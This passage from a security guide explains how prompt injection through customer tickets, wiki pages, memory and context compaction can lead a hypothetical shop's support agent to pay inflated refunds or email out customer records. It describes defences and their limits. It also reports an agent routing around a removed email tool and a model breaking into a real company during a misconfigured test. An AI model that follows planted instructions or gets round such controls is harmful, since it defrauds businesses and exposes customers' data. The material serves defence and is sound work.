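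Even with a cap, the harm depends on how long an attack goes unnoticed. At $2,000 a day, an attack that goes unnoticed for 30 days can cost $60,000. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations take an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. At the same daily rate, that would cost $134,000. The 67-day figure comes from incidents involving people, so it illustrates the risk of slow detection but is not an estimate for agents.

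Task tampering is the kind of attack most likely to last that long. Each kettle refunded at $190 costs the shop $126 more than it should. Ten of those refunds a week would cost an extra $1,260, and each day's refunds could still stay well below the cap.

The equivalent figure for disclosure is the number of people whose records could get out. Suppose the shop has 40,000 customers and each database search returns up to 100 records. The agent could copy every customer's record in 400 searches. At one search every ten seconds, that takes a little over an hour, so noticing after six hours would be too late to protect any of the records.

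If the database lets each session open only the record of the customer who sent the ticket, an attacker who plants text in their own ticket can get only their own record. But customers' complaints also reach the wiki page on known faults, and text planted there could affect every session that opens the page. At 50 tickets an hour for six hours, the attacker could get up to 300 records.

### Do worst-case ratings make every agent look equally dangerous?

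If 98 of 100 agent products combine private data, outsiders' text and a way to send data out, a rating based on that combination alone puts nearly all of them in the top class and doesn't help a manager decide what to fix. Counting the enforced controls is meant to solve this, and the shop's figures let us test whether it does. The next table compares four versions of the agent, all of which read the same untrusted tickets.

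| Version of the support agent | Most it could refund in six hours | Most customers whose records it could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| As it runs now | $60,000 | 40,000 |
| With a $2,000 daily cap | $2,000 | 40,000 |
| With the cap, and access only to the ticket's customer | $2,000 | 300 |
| Reads only the ticket and the refund policy, and drafts replies for staff to send | $0 | 0 |

The versions differ greatly in the harm they could cause. The cap reduces the possible refunds by a factor of 30, and the narrower access reduces the possible disclosure by a factor of more than 130. The second row shows why a single overall score would be misleading, since the cap limits refunds but doesn't protect customers' privacy. Even the last version could cause harm, because staff could act on a false draft.

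The method works only if each control covers every route to the harm. Owiredu-Ashley tested a defence that removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, from an agent built on GPT-4o mini. The benchmark's attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. But in one of the 55 defended runs, the agent delivered the message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark recorded that run as safe because it checked only for an email. This is one run on a weak model, but a team that treated removing the email tool as a full control would have missed this route too.

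To avoid this, a team can define each control by the outcome it prevents, such as customer data reaching an outside address, and then check every route on the map to that outcome. At the shop, the $2,000 figure covers only refunds. If planted text made the agent send a forged invoice to the invoice mailbox and somebody paid it, the loss would not count towards the refund cap.

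## Is there an open path from untrusted content to a consequential action?

A path is open if text that an outsider wrote can lead to a consequential action without crossing an independent boundary. The forged invoice could take such a path even though none of its steps looks dangerous on its own, so a team has to check how the map's entries connect. Three short rules give a first answer within minutes, and a full search of the map finds paths that those rules miss.

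### Three quick tests

The first test is whether an agent has the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. Vendors had fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out. But people who connect tools from several suppliers have no vendor to do this for them. A single tool can also supply all three elements. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone could file, read private code, and create pull requests that exposed that code.

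The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no access to private data that reads tickets and pays refunds passes the test, even though a stranger could use it to take money.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
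- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta uses an email assistant to illustrate the allowed pairs. An assistant with B and C can read its owner's mailbox and send replies, but processes only messages from trusted senders. One with A and C can read mail from anyone and send messages, but runs in a test environment that holds no sensitive data. One with A and B can read everything, but sends a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

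An agent can also switch pairs during a session, if it cannot switch back. For example, it could browse the web with no access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains that access. Any planted text would still be in the context, but the agent could not send out what it reads next. If it could turn communication back on, the planted text could again cause it to leak data.

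The third test comes from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and David C recommends it for its simplicity. When a model processes information from someone, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". At the hypothetical kitchen-equipment shop, an agent that read a customer's ticket would have only that customer's privileges. It could look up her orders but nobody else's, and it could not pay a refund, because customers cannot pay refunds to themselves.

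This rule is strict enough to stop the attack, but it would also stop most of the agent's work. It depends on knowing who wrote the text. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into the wiki, an agent that reads it should have the customer's privileges, not the employee's.

### What an agent without private data can still damage

Meta's diagram originally labelled each overlap of two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule for covering more than theft, but objected to that label because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, not only private data, so an agent without B can write and communicate freely only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox.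 Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection as far as the definition goes, but the team still has to decide which systems matter, and to whom, before anyone can apply the rule. One of Meta's examples of an agent with A and C is a research assistant that fills in web forms and sends requests to arbitrary addresses, using a browser that holds no logins. Planted text could still make it submit abusive messages or flood another company's website with requests, which would harm someone other than its user.

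An attacker can also waste the agent's resources. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) identifies resource drain as one of the primary failure modes of *data agents*, which answer questions by querying databases and running analyses. Broad searching and repeated checking help these agents do their ordinary work, so an attacker can waste resources by getting them to do more of both.

Meta's rule also does not prevent an agent from giving false answers, which Meta lists among the lesser outcomes. But when hidden text in one candidate's CV produces a false score, that score alone is enough to make other candidates lose an interview.

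The next table applies the tests to four invented agents.

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The support agent as it runs now | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| An agent that reads tickets and can only pay refunds | Passes, as it has no private data | Fails, as payment is a sensitive system | Fails |
| An agent that answers strangers from the shop's public social media account | Passes | Depends on whether the account counts as sensitive | Fails, as strangers may not post as the shop |
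| A nightly agent that reads saved remarks and customer records, then emails offers | Passes if the team trusts the remarks | Passes if the team trusts the remarks | Passes if the team trusts the remarks |

The last agent is the most worrying because one mistake, trusting the remarks, lets it pass every test. Customers' words can reach the remarks through the support agent, but the quick tests don't check the team's judgement of each source.

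### Searching the map as a graph

The full test treats the map as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The nodes are authors, stores such as mailboxes and databases, sessions, tools and destinations. An arrow means that content or a command can pass from one node to the next. The team then searches forward:

1. Mark every untrusted author.
2. Follow each arrow that leaves a marked node, and mark the node at its end.
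3. Stop at an arrow if an independent boundary on it would block the harm in question.
4. Repeat until no new node gets a mark.
5. Look for marked consequential actions. Each one lies at the end of an open path.

Let *V* be the nodes, *E* the arrows, and *B* the arrows that such a boundary blocks. A path is open if a search from an untrusted author can reach a consequential action in (*V*, *E* \ *B*), the map with the blocked arrows removed. *Agentproof* (2026) uses standard graph searches for a closely related check, whether an approval step must come before a sensitive tool. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus arrows, and the shop's map is small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

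Most errors come from how the graph is drawn. A session needs an arrow to every tool the agent's permissions cover, including tools it has never used, which overstates what any single run would do. In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) accept the same overstatement in a program that builds such graphs from an agent's source code. They write a possible transfer of control as (*a*, *g*, *t*), where agent *a* can pass control through guard *g* to target *t*, which is a tool or another agent. If there is no guard, *g* is ⊥.

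The worked example has two agents. One searches the web and can hand work to the other, which can send email. The first agent's tool list doesn't include email, but the graph connects web search to email through the hand-off. That path would be open if the email tool didn't require approval.

Wang and colleagues ran their program on 5,399 real agent programs and reported 238 risks of this kind. These are routes that the code appears to permit, not successful attacks. The program can't analyse finished products such as Claude Code or agents built without writing code, so their owners have to draw the graph themselves.

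The $200 spending limit blocks only refunds above that amount, so the team should draw one node on the map for those refunds and another for smaller ones. A single "refund" node would make the limit seem to guard all refunds.

The search should also continue past the first consequential action, since a changed delivery address leads on to a parcel sent to a stranger.

### Trust labels

A team can also check for an open path by tracking each session's trust level. Each piece of content gets a trust label, and a session takes the lowest level of anything it has read. Whatever the session then writes or requests gets that level too.

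Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, state this formally. In their simplest version the labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. The operation ⊔, called a join, combines two labels, and the result is T only if both are T. A session *s* that has read items *y*₁ to *y*ₖ has the label

ℓ(*s*) = ℓ(*y*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*y*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*y*ₖ)

so one untrusted item is enough to make the session untrusted. Software that enforces the rule allows a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments have the label T.

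If every session reads everything it can, the graph search marks the same sessions that the labelling rule labels U. A boundary in the graph corresponds to a check outside the model that lets an action proceed despite the label. In practice, a session reads only some of its possible sources, so a particular run may stay trusted even though the search marks sessions of that type. The graph is better for an assessment because it covers runs that haven't happened yet.

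Labels can also record who might have written a piece of text. If Ana and Ben can edit one page, and Ben and Carla can edit another, then text drawn from both pages has three possible writers. These labels make the privilege-drop rule precise, because a session can be limited to the actions that every possible writer of its context is allowed to take.

To protect secrets, Costa and colleagues also label data with the people allowed to read it. Only people allowed to read all the data used in a result may read that result. If an email draws on a customer's order history, which she and the staff may see, and on supplier prices, which only the staff may see, the agent may send it only to the staff. This second rule doesn't prevent manipulation, but it limits what a manipulated agent can disclose.

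*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, connects tracing to information-flow control, a branch of computer security that it dates to a 1976 paper by Denning. The survey's main lesson is that an agent's behaviour can be unsafe because of what influenced it, as well as because of what it contains. For example, a request to refund $190 on a kettle contains no suspicious words, but it is unsafe because the amount came from a stranger's text.

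Costa and colleagues prove that labels can control data passed directly from one place to another, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. For example, an attacker might infer a fact about a customer from whether the agent replied. Blocking such indirect leaks would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read something confidential.

Strict labels also spread quickly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion", where every item ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish items. The shop's agent opens a ticket at the start of each session, so the rule would make every session untrusted and block the genuine $64 refund too. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the usual compromise for an agent's memory, labelling individual items instead of whole sessions. This lets the agent do more, but an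 attacker who disguises where an item came from may get it a more trusted label than it should have. A team that is only looking for open paths can use the strict version, because a false alarm takes just a few minutes to check.

### Why every component can pass while the path fails

Many security teams review systems with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They often apply it to one component at a time. *Threat modeling agentic AI*, a security consultant's guide (Schneider, 2026), shows how an office assistant could pass such a review. The mailbox authenticates access, the retrieval system filters its inputs, only authorised staff can change the model's instructions, and each tool checks permissions. An attack like EchoLeak would still work, because it uses every component as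 intended.

The same could happen at the shop. The ticket system accepts messages from anyone, as intended. The database answers a service account with valid credentials, the payment service makes a payment below its limit, and the mail service sends from the correct mailbox. A reviewer could approve each component without noticing that a stranger can use a message to choose the query, the amount and the recipient. Whether a path exists depends on how the components connect, so inspecting them separately can't rule one out.

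A careful reviewer using STRIDE might still catch this by objecting that the database account can open every customer's record, and Schneider says that STRIDE does expose the problem when a team applies it to the whole attack path. His own method divides an agent into five zones: inputs, planning, tool use, memory, and communication between agents. For each way in, the team writes a concrete attack story and follows it through the zones, asking what would stop the attack and what would happen if that defence failed. This is a good way to find arrows missing from the map. Once they are drawn, the graph search is more thorough because it doesn't depend on somebody thinking of the right story.

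The Cloud Security Alliance has adopted MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework made for agents. Its creator, Huang (2026), lists seven layers in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. Schneider uses the layers as a final coverage check. Going through them, the shop could ask, for instance, whether its monitoring software also reads tickets.

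In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) argue that MAESTRO also helps a team join small findings into one path. Their scanner found nine threats among 169 data flows in a sample agent. Four were medium-severity gaps where data passed between components without a check. Together, these gaps meant that nothing validated the input between the user and the database. The agent also kept its conversation history, so one successful injection could affect later conversations. Leath and Huang were presenting their own scanner and describe the target only as a representative system, so the example illustrates their argument but does not test it against a path-based use of STRIDE.

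A review that takes MAESTRO's layers one at a time can fail in the same way as a component review. Huang's example is a set of cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Someone reviewing only the infrastructure would have found a misconfigured container, and someone reviewing only the test would have found an inaccurate prompt. Together, the two faults let a model break into a real company and read its production database. No attacker had planted anything, but the case supports Huang's point that a prompt doesn't enforce the limits it states.

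### Arrangements that only look like separation

A tool that only reads web pages can still send data out in the URLs it requests. Any tool that fetches from the web therefore needs an outgoing arrow in the diagram as well as an incoming one.

Meta's example of a travel assistant deals with this by opening only addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones the agent has built. Without the trusted-source requirement, an attacker's page could offer one link for each letter of the alphabet, and the agent could reveal a customer's name by opening the links that spell it, without building any address itself. OpenAI describes a different check for ChatGPT, called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation in an outgoing request. If it finds any, it either blocks the request or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation.

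Text saved to an agent's memory outlasts the session, so tests that look at one session at a time miss attacks that carry over into a later one. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) therefore classes memory-retrieval tools as possible sources of attacker text, alongside tools that search the web or read email.

Suppose one session reads tickets and saves notes, with no access to customer records. A later session reads the notes and the records and sends email, but never opens a ticket. Both sessions can pass the Rule of Two if the team trusts the notes, yet an attacker's text can travel from the ticket to the email. In a post also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a researcher asked whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. He guessed that it doesn't, and thought including it would be crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. Counting the notes as a change of state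 would not be enough here, because the first session would still have only two properties. Each note has to keep its untrusted label when another session reads it, which is how *MemLineage* (2026) handles memory.

IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes a Netskope researcher who considers customer-service agents especially vulnerable to this. In the same article, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that researchers have done most of the demonstrations and that attackers don't yet use the technique widely. Both work for companies that sell security services. A poisoned memory can take effect weeks after being planted, which makes attacks harder to notice and count.

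Long sessions create another path. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can process, many agents have a model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. Planted text may survive in the summary, so compaction doesn't start a new session for security purposes. Under the labelling rule in *SPA* (2026), a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted.

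*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines a control that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request before the agent reads anything else for the task. The control treats the latest user message in the conversation as the request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the software put a model-written summary in that position. The control then treated the summary, including any attacker's data in it, as the user's own words.

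In one test, the user stated which account should receive the rent, and a planted notice gave a different account. After a frontier model summarised the conversation, the control's new permissions allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases. The figure was 59% when a second model derived the permissions. When the control worked from the user's own words, it never allowed the payment. The summarising models usually flagged planted instructions but seldom planted data, because a false account number looks like a real one.

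Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any check that sees only text and has no record of who wrote it:

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

Here *p*_L is the probability that the check accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*_A is the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. *P*_L and *P*_A are the respective distributions of the text that the check sees. The total variation distance TV is 0 when those distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If nothing in the text distinguishes forged records from genuine ones, a check that accepts 95% of genuine records will also accept 95% of forged ones. Better wording in the summary prompt can't change that, so the system needs separate evidence of who wrote the record.

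Dividing the work between two agents doesn't create a boundary either, as the ServiceNow attack and the OMNI-LEAK experiment showed. The message that one agent passes to the other needs its own arrow and keeps its own label. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a design that does separate them. A second agent reads the untrusted page and returns its answer in a sealed, labelled container. The first agent stays trusted until it opens the container. Its own label then drops, and the surrounding software blocks actions that require trust.

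Human approval is a boundary only if the approver can see what is about to happen. Suppose the support agent asks a supervisor to approve a $64 refund for a cracked kettle but requests $190 from the payment service. A supervisor who sees only the agent's message will approve the wrong amount. Attackers can achieve this kind of concealment, and most scenarios in Gray Swan's open competition required it.

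The approval screen should therefore take the amount and recipient from the tool call itself. It should also show the order's price from the database, since $190 may look reasonable to someone who doesn't know what the kettle cost. Even then, people get tired of confirming requests, which Costa and colleagues name as a weakness of approval prompts. Meta notes that a design that satisfies its rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

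### Grading the support agent's paths

Each path from an untrusted author to a consequential action gets one of three grades. It has "no separation" if nothing on the path tells the agent not to take the action. It has "separation by instruction only" if the only protection is text the model is supposed to follow, such as the developer's prompt. It has "enforced separation" if an independent boundary would stop the action even if the attacker controlled the model.

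A detector that screens tickets for planted instructions should not raise a grade to "enforced", even if it runs outside the model, because an adaptive attacker may get past it.

Suppose the shop's developer has written a prompt telling the agent to refund only the order named in the ticket and never to share one customer's details with another. The prompt doesn't mention supplier prices, address changes or saved remarks.

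| Path | What stands in the way | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket → one refund above $200 | The payment service holds it for a supervisor, who sees the order and the amount | Enforced |
| Ticket → refunds of up to $200 on any order | The instruction about the order in the ticket | Instruction only |
| Ticket → other customers' records → email to the sender | The instruction about customers' details | Instruction only |
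| Complaint → known-faults page → any session that opens it → email with customers' records | The same instruction; staff paste the complaint but approve nothing | Instruction only |
| Ticket → supplier prices on the wiki → email to the sender | Nothing | None |
| Delivery note → later session → changed address → parcel sent to a stranger | Nothing | None |
| Ticket → saved remark → later sessions for that customer | Nothing | None |
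| Ticket → forged invoice → invoice mailbox → payment | A bookkeeper compares each invoice with a purchase order that the agent cannot create | Enforced, while she keeps checking |

The payment key on the shop's server isn't in the table because no arrow leads to it from a session.

When a team decides whether a path is open, "instruction only" counts the same as "none", because an instruction can't support a claim that customers' records are safe from a determined attacker. The instruction is still worth having, since it reduces the agent's own mistakes, may stop a crude attack, and gives anyone reading the logs a rule to check the agent's actions against.

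The enforced grade in the first row also covers less than it seems to, because a harm is only as well protected as the weakest path to it. The agent could refund a $380 mixer in two payments of $190. If the shop is worried about losing more than $200 to one customer, that loss can still happen through the second row, where the only protection is an instruction.

Almost any useful support agent will have some open path by this standard, since a ticket has to be able to cause a refund. The shop doesn't need to close every path. It could leave small refunds open and add the $2,000 daily cap, so that untrusted content couldn't cause a larger loss in a day. The shop should first close the two paths that lead to customers' records, because it could not undo a leak.

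## How can reading and acting be separated in an agent already in use?

A stranger who sends the hypothetical shop a ticket might get its support agent to email them other customers' records, and the only safeguard is an instruction in the agent's prompt. The shop's engineer could start to fix this in an afternoon by restricting what the agent's database account can read. Rebuilding the agent so that the model that reads tickets has no tools would take weeks and change how the agent answers customers. It makes sense to start with the quick changes because they limit the damage during the slower work and sometimes make it unnecessary.

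### Removing permissions

The quickest change is to take an action off the agent's tool list, so the model can't call it whatever it has read. Clinton suggests that a team worried about losing its production database remove the delete action and leave searching and reading in place. The agent could still do the same damage through any other tool with the same effect. Clinton warns that an agent with an engineer's browser or command line could delete the database that way. Removing the action also prevents the agent from doing any work that needs it.

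Sometimes a team can let an agent prepare an action but not complete it. An agent that may draft email but not send it still does most of the writing, and Clinton recommends this default for a personal agent that handles email and also searches the web. A person then decides whether to send each draft, but an attacker can still influence what it contains. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that an email can hide data in non-printing characters, which even a careful reader would miss. Staff at the shop would also have to read every reply, and the shop has the agent largely to save them that work.

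Limiting credentials to the current task would help the shop more. Instead of using the account that opens every record, the shop's software could look up who sent the ticket and get a credential that opens only that customer's record and expires with the session. The software has to do this before the model runs, because planted text could make the model name a different customer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend much the same for a furniture retailer's chatbot. Planted text in a ticket then can't reach other customers' data, but it can still misuse the one record that is open. A customer who writes from an unfamiliar address also gets no help with her order until she proves who she is.

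Another control protects the credentials that tools use. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, describes "sealed" tools. A separate process holds each tool's credential and makes the call in a fixed format. The agent chooses the tool and fills in its parameters, but it can't change the web address and so can't send the credential to an attacker. Engineers have to define every integration in advance, so the agent can't improvise new ones. A manipulated agent can still misuse a sealed refund tool, because it can request a refund without seeing the credential.

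The shop needs spending caps. The $2,000 daily limit bounds the total, and a second rule capping total refunds on each order at its price would stop the agent from refunding $190 for a $64 kettle. Both rules belong in the payment service, where the model can't alter them. Neither would stop an undeserved refund of the full $64.

### Limiting where data can go

An egress allowlist blocks the last step of a data leak. All traffic from the agent's environment passes through a proxy that the environment can't reconfigure, and the proxy forwards only requests to destinations the team has chosen. Clinton calls this the strongest control against prompt injection because it works even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions and collected the data.

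A list of allowed destinations fails when one of them passes data on, as the Microsoft Teams service did in EchoLeak. It would also do little for the shop, whose agent leaks data by email, because the mail service has to be on the list. The shop needs an equivalent rule inside the mail service, so that the agent's messages go only to the courier and the address on the ticket's customer record.

Customer data can still leak under that rule. Suppose the agent reads planted text on the wiki's known-faults page during a session about another customer. The text could make the agent send her a reply with an image that leaks her order history when her mail program loads it, as in EchoLeak. So the mail service should also remove external images and links.

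Strict allowlists take more work for agents that do research or call new services, because somebody has to approve every new destination. McKerchar adds that inspecting encrypted traffic can be expensive and that network controls fail in ways that are hard to debug. He suggests starting with logs alone to learn what normal traffic looks like, then adding alerts for large uploads and newly registered domains. Logs and alerts don't separate reading from acting until somebody also turns on blocking.

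### How well people catch bad actions

Requiring approval keeps an action available to the agent but has a person decide whether it goes ahead. That helps only if people notice bad requests, and the largest measurement so far suggests that they usually don't.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans.

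Anthropic had a stake in the comparison because it published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that would not obviously explain why they did worse as they saw more prompts.

The classifier may well be better than a tired person, but like any detector it isn't an independent boundary. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, tested it with synthetic attacks, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

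The information in the permission prompt also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed each volunteer one of four versions of the prompt. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so a reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to recognise that the request is unsafe.

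| What the approval prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

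Showing more information fairly clearly helps, but it is unclear whether the last step does, since the adjusted difference ranges from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. The volunteers probably also paid more attention than a real reviewer, who would hardly ever see a bad request.

Even with the best prompt, 24.2% of unsafe requests got through. If each request's outcome were independent, an attacker who could put four in front of reviewers would get at least one approved about 67% of the time. An approval step therefore needs to be backed by a cap whenever an attacker can keep trying.

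Sending reviewers fewer approval requests helps keep them alert. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a rule that requires human approval only when untrusted content may have influenced an action that the fixed policy would otherwise allow. Attack success fell from 23.1% to 8.7%, with 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. Requiring approval only for the most severe actions had no benefit, because the policy had already blocked them. When the researchers modelled reviewers who tire and attackers who flood them with requests, the remaining harm rose from 0.11 to 0.39 on a ten-point scale.

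At that rate, 50 tickets an hour at the shop would produce about 28 requests. If each took as long as the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, someone would spend about 16 minutes of every hour on them and would probably soon stop reading them.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 agent systems and finds that most ask the user to approve each command or tool call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. When a familiar-looking command runs a set-up script, the user can't tell from the command what the script contains.

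A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether an agent's work is sound. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied how 303 people responded when a compromised agent tried to deceive them. Effective warnings interrupted the work and took little effort to check.

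The shop should therefore ask its supervisor to approve only rare requests, such as refunds above $200. Her approval should apply only to that exact request, so that the agent can't change the amount afterwards. For irreversible actions, McKerchar would also require a passkey, which ties the approval to a particular request and a physical gesture that the agent can't imitate. He would control changes to the agent's own tools or network rules just as strictly, since planted text could otherwise give the agent new powers that outlast the session.

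### A reader without tools

All the changes so far leave one model both reading tickets and choosing actions. A redesign can separate the two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues aim to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action once an agent has taken it in. They accept that the resulting agents can't do arbitrary tasks, and doubt that anyone can make general-purpose agents reliably safe with current language models.

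One way to do it uses two models, a reader and an actor.

1. The actor, which has the tools, sees only the trusted request. It asks the reader to process a ticket.
2. The reader, which has no tools, reads the ticket and fills in a form.
3. Ordinary code checks the form and rejects anything that doesn't fit.
4. The actor receives the completed fields and chooses the next action from them.

Passing only structured fields from the model that reads to the model that can act cuts the read path between them, provided that the fields are narrow. A yes-or-no answer, a number within a range or a choice from a short list has no room for instructions, but a free-text field called "summary" does. Including one would reopen the path, even though the diagram would still show two separate models.

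Some tasks need text that can't be chosen from a list, such as a new delivery address. For these, the software can give the actor a placeholder and insert the real text only when the tool runs. The actor then can't follow instructions hidden in the text, but the parcel still goes to whatever address the text contains.

The attacker can also make the reader put false information in the permitted fields, such as a cracked lid on an intact kettle. Giving each document its own reader limits the effect to that document. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects a month's invoices. Each reader reports only whether its file is an invoice, so a malicious file can be wrongly included but can't affect the others.

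Wen and colleagues built a version of this called AgentSys. A worker in its own context handles each tool call, and only values that match a set format return to the main agent. With isolation alone, 2.19% of attacks succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark. With further checks on tool calls and suspicious text, the rate was 0.78% on AgentDojo and 4.25% on a second benchmark, ASB. The defended agent completed 64.36% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent's 63.54%. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the main agent's shorter context, which leaves out irrelevant tool output. The design requires extra model calls, and someone has to define the fields in the return format.

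### A plan fixed before reading

A second redesign lets the agent read any content but fixes its actions beforehand. The model reads the user's request and writes a list of tool calls before fetching any outside content. The software blocks any call that isn't on the list.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two steps: read the calendar, then email the boss at the address the user gave. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email, which comes from the calendar. A fixed plan therefore prevents control-flow manipulation but not data-flow manipulation, so planted text could still raise the kettle refund to $190.

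Broad tools weaken the protection further. If a plan lets an agent find and move files, an attacker could use it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

The larger difficulty for the shop is that the support team asks only for the next ticket, so the agent has to read the customer's message before it can determine whether the ticket needs a refund, an address change or a message to the courier. The pattern suits an email assistant better, because its user normally says what to do. The shop could get part of the benefit by writing a fixed plan for each common kind of ticket and letting the reader choose among them. A manipulated reader could choose the wrong plan but couldn't add steps to it.

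### CaMeL and rules for each value

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, combines the reader with a stricter plan. Suppose a supervisor at the shop asks the agent to refund a particular order in full and send the customer a short explanation based on her ticket.

1. A model that sees only the supervisor's request writes a small program. It looks up the order, refunds the order's price, gets the explanation written and emails it.
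2. Software runs the program line by line. When it needs text from the ticket, it calls a second model that has no tools.
3. The software records where every value came from. The price came from the order system, and the explanation came from the customer's ticket.
4. Before each consequential call, a fixed policy checks those origins. It could accept a refund amount only from the order system, for example, while allowing text based on a ticket to go back to its author.

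The program fixes the sequence of actions, and the policy governs the values that a plan alone leaves open. The attacker can still influence any value the policy accepts from untrusted text, such as the wording of the explanation.

How much separating reading from acting limits an agent depends heavily on its tasks. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require agents to change their plans as they learn more. CaMeL completed none of those tasks with any of the four models tested. Ma and colleagues were testing CaMeL as a rival to their own system. AgentDyn also requires the flexibility that CaMeL gives up, so the result doesn't mean that CaMeL would fail at routine work with a known procedure.

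Their system, ROPE, drops the fixed program and keeps the checks on values. Before deployment, the team lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, marks the arguments that could do harm, and sets a default rule for where each may come from. When a task arrives, a model given only trusted information adapts those rules to the request. The agent then works freely, while ordinary software uses evidence such as an authenticated sender's address to record where each piece of content came from. Before a sensitive tool runs, the software checks the value of each marked argument.

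In slightly simplified notation, a rule *m* that restricts a value's origin admits the set

Adm(*m*) = {*v* : *v* occurs whole in some text *c* ∈ *C*(*a*), for some source *a* ∈ *A*(*m*)}

where *A*(*m*) is the set of sources the rule accepts and *C*(*a*) holds the texts that have arrived from source *a* so far. "Whole" means that 64 doesn't match part of 164. Suppose the shop accepts refund amounts only from the order system. A ticket that asks for $190 adds nothing to the accepted texts, so no rewording of the ticket can make the check accept that figure.

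The rule can still accept wrong values and reject correct ones. If the customer once bought a $190 toaster, 190 appears in her order history, and planted text could get the agent to use that amount for the kettle. If the shop wants to refund 20% of the kettle's price as an apology, the check rejects the correct $12.80 because that figure appears in no record. ROPE also leaves some arguments unrestricted, including the wording of an email the user asked the agent to write.

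The next table gives Ma and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn without any attack.

| Defence | What it restricts | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 46.7% |
| ROPE | The origin of sensitive values | 36.7% |
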